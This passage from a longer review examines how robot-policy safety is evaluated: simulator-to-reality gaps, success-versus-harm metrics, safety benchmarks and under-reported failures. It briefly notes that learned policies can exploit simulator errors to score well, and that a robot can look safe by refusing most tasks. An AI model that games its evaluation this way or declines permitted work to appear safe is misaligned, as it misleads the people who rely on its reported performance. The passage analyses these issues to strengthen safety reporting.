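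Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the difference between the two environments from the difference in how well a policy does in them. If $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ are the policy's average total rewards, the performance gap is

$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| .$$

The gap between a policy's reward in simulation and its reward on the physical robot can be small even when the simulator is crude, if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors. The gap also depends on what is rewarded. If the robot is rewarded only for clearing the table, the gap can be zero even though the physical arm presses on the glasses ten times as hard as the simulated one.

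### Where simulators depart from the world

The first two columns below summarise some of the departures that Aljalbout and colleagues list. The last applies them to the table-clearing arm.

| Part of the world | What simulators usually do | Possible effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Replace deforming surfaces with points, springs and simplified friction | The force on a glass is wrong |
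| Friction and mass | Use estimated values that stay fixed | A wet plate slips out of the gripper |
| Motors | Deliver the commanded force immediately | The arm stops later than expected |
| Sensors | Add simple random noise | A glass vanishes from the depth image |
| People | Follow set patterns, with basic reactions | A child reaches where no simulated person did |
| Wear and heat | Leave them out | The arm's movements drift during a long shift |

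Contact modeling probably matters most for predicting how bad an accident would be. Abuelsamen explains that in one common type of simulator, objects that press together overlap slightly, and the depth of the overlap depends on a stiffness that somebody chose. That stiffness also affects the force of an impact. If a part of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ hits a surface that behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, the peak force is $v\sqrt{mk}$. For 2 kg at 0.5 m/s, raising the stiffness from 10,000 N/m to 1,000,000 N/m raises the peak force from about 71 N to about 710 N, but the collision count is one in both cases.

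Motor delay affects whether an accident happens at all. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop. A 50-millisecond delay before braking adds 5 cm, so an arm that stops 4 cm short of someone's hand in a simulator without the delay would hit the hand in reality.

Simulated people are the hardest part of a simulation to correct. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about human behaviour, for instance by relying on people to step aside. Engineers can measure friction and delay on the physical robot, but it would be unsafe to test how children react when it bumps into them.

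Abuelsamen finds that poor transfer is usually caused by perception or motors, not contact. Much of that evidence is about whether the robot completed its task, though, and a hand can complete a task while squeezing too hard. Accurate physics still helps robots complete tasks. In one experiment that Abuelsamen describes, researchers tuned several simulators to match a physical robot. The policy from the best-matched simulator grasped the object in 8 of 10 physical attempts, and the policy from the worst-matched simulator grasped it in none.

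Simulation can also overestimate collisions. Many laboratories limit a physical robot's movement with virtual walls that the simulator lacks, so the physical robot may have fewer collisions than the simulated one.

### SIMPLER and the ranking of policies

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) made an influential comparison of simulated and physical results for robot arms. They built SIMPLER, also known as SimplerEnv, to test policies trained on physical data. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene and copied real textures onto the objects.

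They then compared six policies in simulation and on a physical Google robot. The Pearson correlation between simulated and physical success rates averaged 0.92 across three groups of tasks. The coefficient is 1 when the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 when they have no linear relationship. It was only 0.31 for a simpler method, which measures how closely each policy predicts the actions in recorded demonstrations.

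The six policies differed widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. One was RT-1 from the very beginning of its training, and even a crude simulator could probably distinguish it from the finished version. Li and colleagues point out that correlation does not account for the range of the scores, and they propose a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest gap in physical success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. MMRV is the average of these gaps, so it is zero when the simulator misorders no policies with different physical success rates. SIMPLER's MMRV averaged 0.056.

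The researchers' best evidence for simulation is that it revealed a policy's weakness before anyone saw it on the physical robot. In the simulator, the policy, Octo-Base, was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, succeeding in 0% of runs with the untuned arm and 29.3% with one of the tuned versions. When the researchers then wrapped the physical arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive than another policy, RT-1-X.

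Li and colleagues say they aim only to show which policies are better, not to replace physical tests. When they varied the weight of a drink can and the friction of the gripper and drawers, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the rankings stayed mostly the same. An error of that size is acceptable for choosing between two policies but too large for determining whether an arm drops 1% of glasses or 10%.

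Newer studies judge simulators in much the same way. *H2RBench* (2026) compares success rates for 16 combinations of method and task, and *SimFoundry* (2026) uses success rates or normalised rewards. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes the purpose as "preserving real-world model-selection decisions". *H2RBench* pools its tasks because each task has only four methods, too few for a stable ranking. That is reasonable, but pooling can make a simulator look more predictive than it is. If some tasks are easy both in simulation and on physical robots, and others are hard in both, the correlation will be high even if the simulated results don't distinguish between the methods.

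### Six successes in simulation, 47 on the arm

Zhou and colleagues, who built the AutoEval test stations, tested six policies on four tasks. For each combination, they did 50 simulated runs in SIMPLER, and people ran and scored 50 physical trials. One policy, Open π0, put a plastic aubergine in a sink in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 physical ones.

The table gives successes out of 50. Its last two columns follow from Zhou and colleagues' counts.

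| Task | Best policy on the physical arm | Same policy in simulation | Best policy in simulation | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | OpenVLA, 40 | 32 | Open π0, 34 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Close drawer | MiniVLA, 49 | 23 | SuSIE, 41 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Aubergine to basket | MiniVLA, 38 | 10 | Open π0, 45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Aubergine to sink | Open π0, 47 | 6 | Open π0, 6 | 0.85 | 0 |

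The simulator ranked the policies correctly on the sink task, although Abuelsamen cites the result as evidence that simulated rankings differ from physical ones. Open π0 was the best policy both in simulation and on the physical arm, where the other five never succeeded. MMRV was zero, its best possible value, and the correlation was high, at 0.85. Yet the simulated success rate was wrong by 82 percentage points, so good scores on these two measures don't show that a simulated failure rate is accurate.

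The ranking errors are in the middle two rows. On the drawer-closing task, SuSIE ranked first in simulation but succeeded in only 13 physical trials, while OpenVLA succeeded in 2 simulated trials and 46 physical ones. On the basket task, Open π0 succeeded 45 times in simulation but only 7 times on the physical robot. Such overestimates are more worrying for safety than underestimates, because a developer who trusted the simulator would have put an unreliable policy on the robot.

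Zhou and colleagues built the drawer scene from Li and colleagues' instructions, so they may have introduced some of the error in that scene. But the basket task was part of the original SIMPLER, and its correlation was the lowest of the four. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others. A simulator that accurately predicts how one policy performs in reality may therefore be misleading about another.

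### The same grasps in two simulators?

Simulated results can also differ from each other. In *Bimanual Grasp Synthesis for Dexterous Robot Hands*, Shao and Xiao (2024) generated grasps in which two robot hands hold a large object, such as a bucket. In the Isaac Gym simulator, 54% of the grasps succeeded. According to Abuelsamen, researchers later re-ran the same grasps in another simulator, MuJoCo, with lower friction, and about half as many succeeded.

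Shao and Xiao used a friction coefficient of 3, and the later *BiDexGrasp* (2026) used 0.6. To hold a 1 kg object by friction alone, hands pressing on its sides need a combined force of about 3.3 N at the higher value and 16 N at the lower one. A robot that learned its grip at the higher value might press too lightly and drop a real pot, while one that learned with too little friction might press hard enough to crack a glass.

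But friction may not be the only difference. *BiDexGrasp* reports generating 60,000 new grasps for each method, on objects scaled to between 30 and 80 cm, whereas Abuelsamen describes the grasps as identical. So the objects and grasps may both have changed along with the simulator. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a simulated success rate reported without its settings, but it doesn't measure how much the two simulators' results would differ on the same objects and grasps.

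### Correcting simulation with paired trials

A developer with an imperfect simulator can measure its error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with $n$ paired trials, in which they test the policy physically and then simulate the same object in the same position. They also run $N$ further simulations. Write $Y_i$ for the physical score in pair $i$, $f_i$ for the simulated score in that pair, and $f'_j$ for the score in further simulation $j$. The estimate of the policy's average physical score is

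$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated average. The second is the simulation's average error in the paired trials. If simulated results are always 10 points too high, the second term subtracts exactly 10 points.

They tried this on an arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. The arm scored 0 if it never grasped the object and 1 if it finished the task. The researchers tested one policy, which had learned only to move a tomato, on other objects. They tested the other policy, π0, with objects in four positions and then in the three easiest. The table uses their averages and variances for 60 pairs. The standard errors, which give the typical size of the chance error in an average, are calculated from the variances.

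| | Tomato policy | π0, four positions | π0, three easiest positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between paired scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average of further simulations | 0.174 | 0.772 | 0.928 |
| Physical average in the pairs | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Simulated average in the pairs | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.232 | 0.777 | 0.979 |
| Standard error, physical trials alone | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
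| Standard error of the correction | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.022 |

For the tomato policy, simulated scores were too low by 0.246 − 0.188 = 0.058, and adding this to 0.174 gives 0.232. The correction is less noisy than the physical scores because objects that were difficult for the physical arm were usually difficult in simulation too. In the last column, the simulated and physical scores were unrelated, so subtracting one from the other only added noise, and the developer would have done better to ignore the simulator.

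The method saved more than 25% of the physical trials for the tomato policy. For π0, it saved more than 20% in four positions and none in the three easiest. A saving of 25% means that 60 physical trials give as narrow a confidence interval as about 80 would without simulation. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations, but adding more stopped narrowing the interval once most of the uncertainty came from the 60 pairs of physical and simulated trials.

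The corrected estimate can also be off if the simulated objects are harder or easier than the physical ones. In the middle column, it is almost five points below the physical average, even though simulation was nearly unbiased in the pairs. The further simulations used objects from a public library, which seem to have been harder than the 120 physical ones. The method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, which Badithela and colleagues acknowledge was only approximately true.

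### Agreement on success and agreement on harm

These comparisons all measure success, progress or reward. They help in choosing a policy, but they don't validate simulated collision counts, peak forces or near misses. An arm could put the aubergine in the sink 47 times both in simulation and in reality, yet hit the tap in half of the physical runs and none of the simulated ones. AutoEval also leaves out attempts that ended in motor failure, which removes some of the relevant evidence.

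Cinun and Hu came closer with their four-legged robot, but they separated harmful failures from timeouts only in simulation, so readers can't compare harm in simulation with harm in physical tests.

Success may be the usual measure partly because it is easy to see. A camera can show that a bowl is in the basket, but measuring how hard the gripper pressed takes a force sensor. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators record exact collisions, which a physical robot often can't detect. The comparison therefore lacks physical safety data.

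Badithela and colleagues' formula would work for measures of harm, because it accepts any score with fixed limits. Suppose the arm carries glasses in 1,000 simulated runs, with an average peak grip force of 12 N. In 50 paired runs with the same glasses, a sensor on the physical gripper records an average of 18 N, while the simulator gives 13 N. Adding the 5 N difference to the original 12 N gives a corrected average of 17 N, which might be enough to rule out carrying the thinner glasses.

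Rare accidents are much harder to predict in simulation. Suppose the arm knocks over a glass in 2% of both simulated and physical runs, but in different set-ups. The simulated accident rate is then correct, but subtracting the simulated scores from the physical ones doubles the variance. When the two sets of scores vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5 before simulation reduces the number of physical trials needed. In this example, the simulated arm would have to knock over a glass in more than half of the set-ups in which the physical arm does. The failure with π0 in its easiest positions was a mild version of this problem, because π0 did so well there that the simulator had few failures to predict. A robot that is nearly safe enough to use would present the same problem.

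### Learned world models as test environments

A newer kind of simulator, called a learned world model, learns from recordings instead of using equations written by engineers. It takes the current scene and a proposed action and predicts what happens next, often as video. Badithela and colleagues say that such models can produce a new test scene from a text description or a photograph, while a physics simulation takes a lot of work to set up. They also warn that video models can hallucinate, and they leave measuring agreement with physical trials to future work.

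*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) says that a world model's value as a test depends on whether it is independent of the robot it evaluates and covers the conditions in which the robot will be used. A world model could easily lack that independence. If a company trains its policy and its world model on the same recordings, and none of them includes a glass door, the robot may drive into one while the world model predicts a clear path. A physics simulator can also lack glass doors, but an engineer can discover the omission by checking its list of objects.

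Realistic video can make such errors harder to spot, because it may look convincing even when the physics is impossible. A model trained on thousands of careful demonstrations and no breakages might show a glass surviving any fall. This matters for methods such as *SafeDojo*, whose video model also predicts collisions. Those predictions need checking against physical collisions, including some that were not in the model's training data.

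Some researchers combine the two approaches by keeping the physics simulator and training a neural network on the difference between its predictions and recorded motion. Aljalbout and colleagues describe versions of this for contact, friction and the airflow around fast drones. The network can correct errors that show up in the recordings, but not errors in how the simulator models an impact that nobody recorded.

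### What a simulation-only paper can claim

Researchers have good reasons to publish results without a physical robot. Simulation is a cheap and safe way to test early ideas and dangerous situations, and it lets people without a robotics laboratory take part. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from scratch on a physical robot as likely to be "highly unsafe and time-consuming". The researchers trained their policies in simulation before carrying out more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car.

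Critics object that the resulting safety claims apply only to the simulator. No number of collision-free simulated runs puts an upper bound on how much the simulation differs from reality. Policies can also learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy to a physical robot can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

Another problem can arise when a robot keeps learning after the transfer, according to As and colleagues. Their robots use an estimate, learned in simulation, of how good each action is. This estimate may overrate some actions on the physical robot. The policy then chooses those actions more often and gets into situations where the estimate is even worse, which can destroy skills it already had. The researchers prevented this by keeping simulated experience in the training data and by updating the policy less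 often than the estimate. Without such precautions, a policy that was safe in simulation and when first transferred to the robot might become unsafe as it keeps learning.

Critics are right that simulated results can't establish that a physical robot is safe, but simulation can support other claims, as its defenders say. Researchers can use it to show that one method breaks fewer rules than another under the same simulated physics, or that a policy has a weakness worth testing, as with the gift-wrapped arm. They can also measure how much a result depends on uncertain settings, such as friction and motor delay. If a method reduces collisions at every plausible value of both, there is more reason to expect the same on a physical robot than if researchers tried only one value of each.

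A simulator's name is not enough to identify the settings used. Abuelsamen points out that an experiment reported as using Isaac Lab may have run on either of two physics engines, which make different errors in simulating contact, and asks researchers to name the engine and solver as well. A simulation-only paper that gave those details could properly claim that its method halved the share of runs with a contact force above 20 N, for friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.9 and motor delays of up to 50 milliseconds. Its results would not show how often a physical arm would break a glass.

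## Which failures papers report and which they leave out

The usual leaderboards for VLAs rank policies by success rate and don't show contact forces, although the simulators behind them can record those forces. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) lists LIBERO and CALVIN among the benchmarks that judge success only by the final state of the scene. Under such a check, a robot that knocks over a child on its way to the sink still succeeds if the plate ends up there, while one that stops for the child and runs out of time fails.

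### Completed tasks and broken rules

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often simulated robots complete a task while breaking a safety rule. They ran 24 policies on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, on kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark, or on both, without changing the tasks or success checks. A program then checked the recording of each run against eight rules. Three limit contact forces to 200 N. The others forbid moving an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object by more than 15°, letting it slip 2 cm in the gripper, overloading a joint, and hitting the robot's own arm. A rule applies only if the robot can obey it and still do the task, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

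Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate in the kitchens. The table divides its 900 runs into four outcomes, with counts calculated from Fan and colleagues' percentages.

| | No rule broken | At least one rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 398 (44%) | 339 (38%) | 737 (82%) |
| Task not completed | 53 (6%) | 110 (12%) | 163 (18%) |
| Total | 451 (50%) | 449 (50%) | 900 |

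The 82% success rate includes all 737 completed runs, whether or not they were safe, and 46% of them broke a rule. Among the nine policies tested in the kitchens, this share ranged from 38% to 56%. On LIBERO, fifteen policies with average success rates above 90% broke a rule in 18–28% of their runs.

A robot that often fails its task may still act unsafely. π0 completed 292 of its 900 kitchen runs, and it broke a rule in about 392 of the 608 failures. Across 18,000 runs that Fan and colleagues pooled, robots broke a rule in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark that separates the same four outcomes, also reports that weaker models fail more dangerously rather than more conservatively.

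These percentages measure rule violations, not accidents. A robot that nudges a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as unsafe, and the simulated scenes contain no people. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task or the threshold may be at fault. The simulator's contact forces may also be inaccurate. The policies' rankings mostly stayed the same under moderate changes to the thresholds, but halving the force limit changed the safety ranking considerably.

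Fan and colleagues also found unsafe successes outside simulation, on a small physical arm. They used labelled video to check two kinds of rule, and 4 of 26 successful runs (15%) broke one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 34%, so the true rate is uncertain.

Counting broken rules treats a contact of 201 N and one of 500 N as equally bad. Fan and colleagues therefore score the worst violation in each run from 0, at the limit, to 1, at twice the limit. For the force rules, the score is

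$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{F - 200}{200}\right)$$

when the peak force $F$ exceeds 200 N. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 300 N scores 0.5. This score changes the picture for π0, which had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchens but the most severe violations. Its unsafe runs averaged about 0.57, compared with 0.40 for its successor π0.5. The scale stops at 1, however, so it can't distinguish 500 N from 5,000 N.

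### Rules about the order of events

A program can check a force limit at any single moment, but other rules depend on what happened earlier. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, wrote rules of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One of them requires a robot that has grasped an object to hold it steadily until releasing it:

$$\Box\,(\text{Grasped} \rightarrow (\text{Stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{Released})).$$

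The box means "at every moment of the run", and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". The letter U stands for "until". Here it means that the grasp must be stable at every step before the release, and that the release must eventually happen. Suppose a robot grasps a glass at one second. The glass slips at two seconds, the gripper catches it again, and the robot sets it down in the right place at four. The run passes a check of the final state, but the robot broke the rule when the glass slipped.

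Taken literally, the formula would also fail a robot that is still holding the glass safely when the recording ends, because the robot has not released it. The version that Huang and colleagues ran accepts this case. They added a second rule for lost grasps because their software could otherwise classify a dropped glass as released.

To prevent contamination, another rule forbids a robot that has touched raw food from grasping ready-to-eat food until it has gone through a cleaning step. A rule like this would catch the robot whose cloth has touched raw chicken.

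Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, five of them in RoboCasa365's kitchens and all seven on LIBERO, with 50 runs per task. Depending on the policy, 29–42% of kitchen runs and 3–27% of LIBERO runs broke at least one rule. SafeVLA-Bench reports higher figures for the kitchens, 47–59% of all runs. The two studies used different rules and sets of tasks, so a percentage of "unsafe" runs means little without the list of rules used to calculate it.

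A long task gives a robot more chances to break a rule. In the kitchens, the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest. To account for the extra chances, Huang and colleagues divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. This rate still more than doubled, from about 0.03 to about 0.075.

They also compared three versions of one model, GR00T N1.5, that differed only in training. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per occasion stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The higher success rate is a large improvement for a buyer who cares about finished tasks, but a paper that reported only that rate would have left out that the robot was still about as likely to break a rule whenever one applied.

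The monitoring software can also make mistakes. A reviewer checked all 81 violations it found in recordings of human operators and agreed with every one, so false alarms seem to be rare, at least in such recordings. The evidence on missed violations is much weaker, because the reviewer checked only 19 of the cases the software passed. Even if those 19 were a random sample, the software could still have missed violations in 15% of the cases it passed.

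### Damage in simulation

Breaking a rule doesn't always break an object. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, estimate the damage itself. Every object in their simulated homes, and the robot, starts with a health of 100. At each step, the software subtracts damage from impacts, squeezing, heat, cold or liquid. For mechanical damage, it subtracts

$$\Lambda \max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\ 0).$$

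$F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a collision. $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, as when a gripper squeezes an object that doesn't move. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each force, $E$ is the load it can bear without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that load. An egg would have a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$. Users choose these values by hand, so the results depend on how accurate their estimates are.

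The benchmark has 32 household tasks, most of which offer a shortcut that causes damage. Balaji and colleagues tested a GR00T model on eight tasks or parts of tasks, without training it on them first. The table gives six of the results.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
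| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an item from the counter to a microwave | 20% | 20% |

Balaji and colleagues write that they ran each task 30 times, but no count out of 30 gives the reported 92%, while all the percentages fit 25 runs. If there were 25, the robot opened the microwave door in 23 runs and caused no damage in one. A run with any damage doesn't count as a safe completion, so a scratched door counts the same as a ruined one. But average health in the microwave-door runs was only 34 out of 100, so some of the damage was more than minor.

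### How failures drop out of a paper

Software counts every violation it can detect in these benchmarks, but people decide what to record and publish from work on physical robots. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for reusing large models on different robots. Three researchers judged where the main work remained for each of 21 methods or groups of methods. Their choices ranged from connecting plans to the robot's skills, through matching its controls and handling contact, to stopping safely and recovering from failure. The researchers placed none of the 21 in the safety and recovery category.

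Domae and colleagues conclude that safety and recovery have not yet become a central research target for these models, not that the problem is solved. The empty safety and recovery category is fairly weak evidence on its own, because each group could have only one main category and the three researchers initially agreed on that category for just ten of the 21 groups. A method with unsolved problems in both contact and recovery could easily have been placed under contact.

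They also searched the main papers and public supplementary material for nine groups of methods, looking for counts of safety events, human interventions and recoveries. They could not find such counts for seven of the nine, including OpenVLA and Octo.

When a paper doesn't report how often a failure occurred, readers can't assume it never did. For example, readers can put an upper limit on the collision rate if a paper reports a series of runs without a collision, but not if it leaves collisions out. They also can't conclude from the omission that the robot was dangerous, since the researchers may have seen no collisions and thought this not worth mentioning.

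Failures can go missing in at least six ways, and the evidence for them varies.

| Route | What readers don't learn | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded trials | How the discarded runs ended | AutoEval leaves attempts that ended in motor failure out of its success rates, and Lynnerup and colleagues excluded an unexplained failure; both disclosed this |
| Uncounted rescues | How often a person stopped or helped the robot | Domae and colleagues found no counts for seven of nine groups |
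| Selected videos | What happened in the runs nobody posted | A possibility |
| Best seed only | How other copies of the policy behaved | A possibility for safety results |
| No severity scale | Whether a contact was a touch or a blow | Fan and colleagues found that several safety benchmarks give only yes-or-no verdicts |
| Undefined success | What the robot could do wrong and still pass | Abuelsamen found no definition in 15 of 113 papers |

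Fan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of random seed could affect a reported improvement. They used their safety labels to retrain π0.5 three times, each with a different seed. The original model broke a rule in 15.0% of test runs, compared with an average of 9.2% for the three retrained copies and 5.5% for the best copy. Fan and colleagues report both the average and the best result. Reporting only the best would have made the improvement look almost two-thirds larger.

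Several omissions can together make a robot look safer than it is, even if every statement in the paper is true. For example, a team might run a robot arm 60 times. In six runs the arm hits the counter so hard that its motors shut down, and the team excludes those runs as hardware faults. Of the other 54 runs, 48 succeed, but in five of those someone caught a falling glass, and in four others the arm knocked over a cup on the way. The paper correctly reports a success rate of 89%, although something harmful happened, or nearly happened, in 15 of the 60 runs. Readers can sometimes catch a paper that contradicts its own code, but they could not detect these omissions without the full log.

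### A 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz

Company announcements leave similar gaps. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a VLA that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as improving dexterity, reliability and safety in real-world environments. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers, with a success rate of 96%.

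According to 凤凰网, DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of trials greatly affects how precise a success rate is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%, but if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval runs from 95% to 97%.

It is also unclear whether the 96% success rate is for single brackets or whole containers. If it is for single brackets and a container takes ten, the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without an error, assuming errors are independent.

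凤凰网's account of the trial doesn't report the number of human interventions, safety stops, dropped brackets or collisions, or whether anyone worked within the robot's reach. The 4% of failures could all be brackets that stayed in the bin, or some could be brackets that fell near a worker. The 96% could include runs in which a person straightened a bracket or the robot struck the container. The article's one safety figure, a 99.5% success rate at resisting harmful instructions disguised as normal requests, concerns deliberate attacks on a different model, Gemini 4 Argon.

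None of this suggests that anyone got hurt. DeepMind and its partners may have kept a detailed log, and the trial was only a proof of concept. A success rate on a working production line is better evidence that a robot is useful than the same rate in a laboratory, but it can't support a claim that the robot is safe to work beside.

### Reasons for thin reporting, and some fuller reports

Recording harm takes much more work than recording success. Wan and colleagues describe human judgements of robot behaviour as costly and sparse. An observer can tell whether a plate is in the sink from a photograph of the final scene. At five seconds each, checking 1,000 photographs takes less than an hour and a half. Watching 1,000 two-minute runs for collisions takes 33 hours, and the observer will still miss some.

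Software can't easily take over this monitoring on a physical robot, which lacks the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts. Huang and colleagues say researchers would first need to measure how much noisy sensors weaken the monitoring. Papers about transferring a model from one robot to another may also leave safety out because they make no claim about it.

Page limits may be one reason papers leave out some failures, but they are a weak reason when a paper has an appendix, where a log of 60 runs would take about a page. Competition may be another. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first of nine policies in the kitchens by success rate but sixth by safety, so a team that publishes both figures may give its rivals grounds for criticism. How much either reason influences what researchers publish is unknown.

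Some researchers already report more. Arkhangelskiy published the rate of safety stops for each policy, and Huang and colleagues published the audit of their own monitoring software. Domae and colleagues propose a report card with a line for stops, unsafe contacts, interventions and recoveries. The card also separates the trials researchers used to adjust a robot from those that measured its final performance, because mixing them makes a success rate harder to interpret.

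Balaji and colleagues' test on a physical arm shows how little space a fuller report needs. They compared two policies on shelving a cereal box near fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop, with ten runs of each task per policy. One policy learned from demonstrations by people who had no information about damage. The other learned from the demonstrations that remained after the researchers removed every one that had caused noticeable damage in simulation. They published three percentages for each policy: tasks completed, tasks completed safely, and runs with unsafe behaviour. If every completed run that wasn't safe counted as unsafe, readers can work out how often each policy succeeded safely, succeeded unsafely, failed safely and failed unsafely.

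| Outcome | No damage information | Damaging demonstrations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 1 | 13 |
| Completed unsafely | 13 | 2 |
| Failed safely | 4 | 4 |
| Failed unsafely | 2 | 1 |

The two policies had almost identical success rates, completing 14 and 15 of their 20 runs, but the first behaved unsafely in 15 runs and the second in three. The researchers judged damage by eye, so they might have missed a hairline crack in a bottle but probably not water on a laptop.

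## What a paper would have to show before deployment

Balaji and colleagues used just three percentages per policy to show that one of their robots usually finished its task unsafely. They did not have to publish those figures, and another team might have chosen different ones. Since late 2025, several research groups have proposed standard lists of what a paper should report, so that readers can compare robots and see what a safety claim covers.

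### Four proposals compared

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) give the shortest list of requirements in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey of tasks such as inserting a plug or wiping a table, where the robot must keep pressing on something as it moves. They want papers to report at least task success, constraint violations, how severe those violations were, efficiency, and how much the results vary between random seeds or repeated runs. Severity should include physical measurements where possible, such as the highest contact force. They also ask researchers to disclose how they tuned the method, including the range of settings they searched, and to test it under conditions they didn't use for tuning.

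In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues focus on defining the safety claim, and want each study to state what must be protected, which event counts as a hazard, how much exposure to that hazard the robot had, and over what period. The study should also state when events begin and end, who or what may intervene, what counts as recovery, and which version of the model the researchers tested. For the table-clearing arm, the protected objects might be glasses, the hazard a contact above 20 N, and the exposure the number of times the arm moved past a glass.

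The table compares these two proposals with Domae and colleagues' report card for models moved to a new robot and with Abuelsamen's test protocol for robot hands. The column for Wang and colleagues also includes items from a longer "benchmark card" they recommend.

| Item | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Domae and colleagues | Abuelsamen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Yes | Yes, alongside safety | Yes, in trials not used for tuning | Yes, with the criterion written in advance |
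| Harmful events | Constraint violations | Defined hazards, with exposure | Unsafe contacts | Not listed for physical trials |
| Severity | Yes, with forces where possible | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Human intervention | Not listed | Who may intervene, and what counts as recovery | Stops, interventions and recoveries | Not listed |
| Variation between seeds | Yes | Seeds and repetitions | Seeds | Range over three training seeds |
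| Changed conditions | Where possible | Yes, reported separately | Not listed | Yes |
| Minimum number of trials | None | None | None | Yes |

All four proposals require more than a success rate, but a paper could follow any one of them and still omit something that another requires. A team could follow Abuelsamen's protocol exactly without reporting any collisions, or follow one of the other three and report collisions in detail after only five trials.

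Researchers agree more about how to present the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the numbers of successful runs, runs with a violation, and safe successful runs side by side. They accept a combined score for comparing many versions during tuning, but a reader of the final results couldn't tell from it whether a low score came from clumsiness, excessive force or slowness. Wang and colleagues also want safety and usefulness reported separately or plotted against each other.

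A robot can look safe merely by rejecting tasks or ending them early, so Wang and colleagues want studies to report safety and capability together. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, list standardized evaluation among the open problems for vision-language-action models (VLAs), and refusals are one reason it is difficult.

The exposure figure also helps when a robot can refuse tasks. Suppose people ask a robot arm to clear 100 tables, and it refuses 90 and clears the other ten without a collision. The 95% upper limit on its collision rate is about 3% per request but 26% per attempt. The per-attempt rate is the relevant one for someone sitting at a table that the robot has agreed to clear.

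Wang and colleagues let researchers choose the unit of exposure, which could be a run, a distance, an hour of operation or an opportunity for contact. The results of two papers could therefore use different units and not be comparable, even if every field were complete. Wang and colleagues accept this because hazards differ so much between kinds of robot, and they ask for explicit definitions instead of identical ones. That is a reasonable start, but groups working on the same task would still need to agree on a unit.

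A paper that claims a robot can stop in an emergency would need to report how quickly it stops, as well as how often its detector is right. Wang and colleagues measure detection delay from the start of the hazard to the first usable alert, and intervention delay from the alert until the stop takes effect. If each delay is 0.2 seconds, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 20 cm before it begins to brake.

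### Abuelsamen's trial counts

Of the four protocols, only Abuelsamen's specifies how many trials to run. It sets a target precision for the result, then calculates how many trials are needed to reach it.

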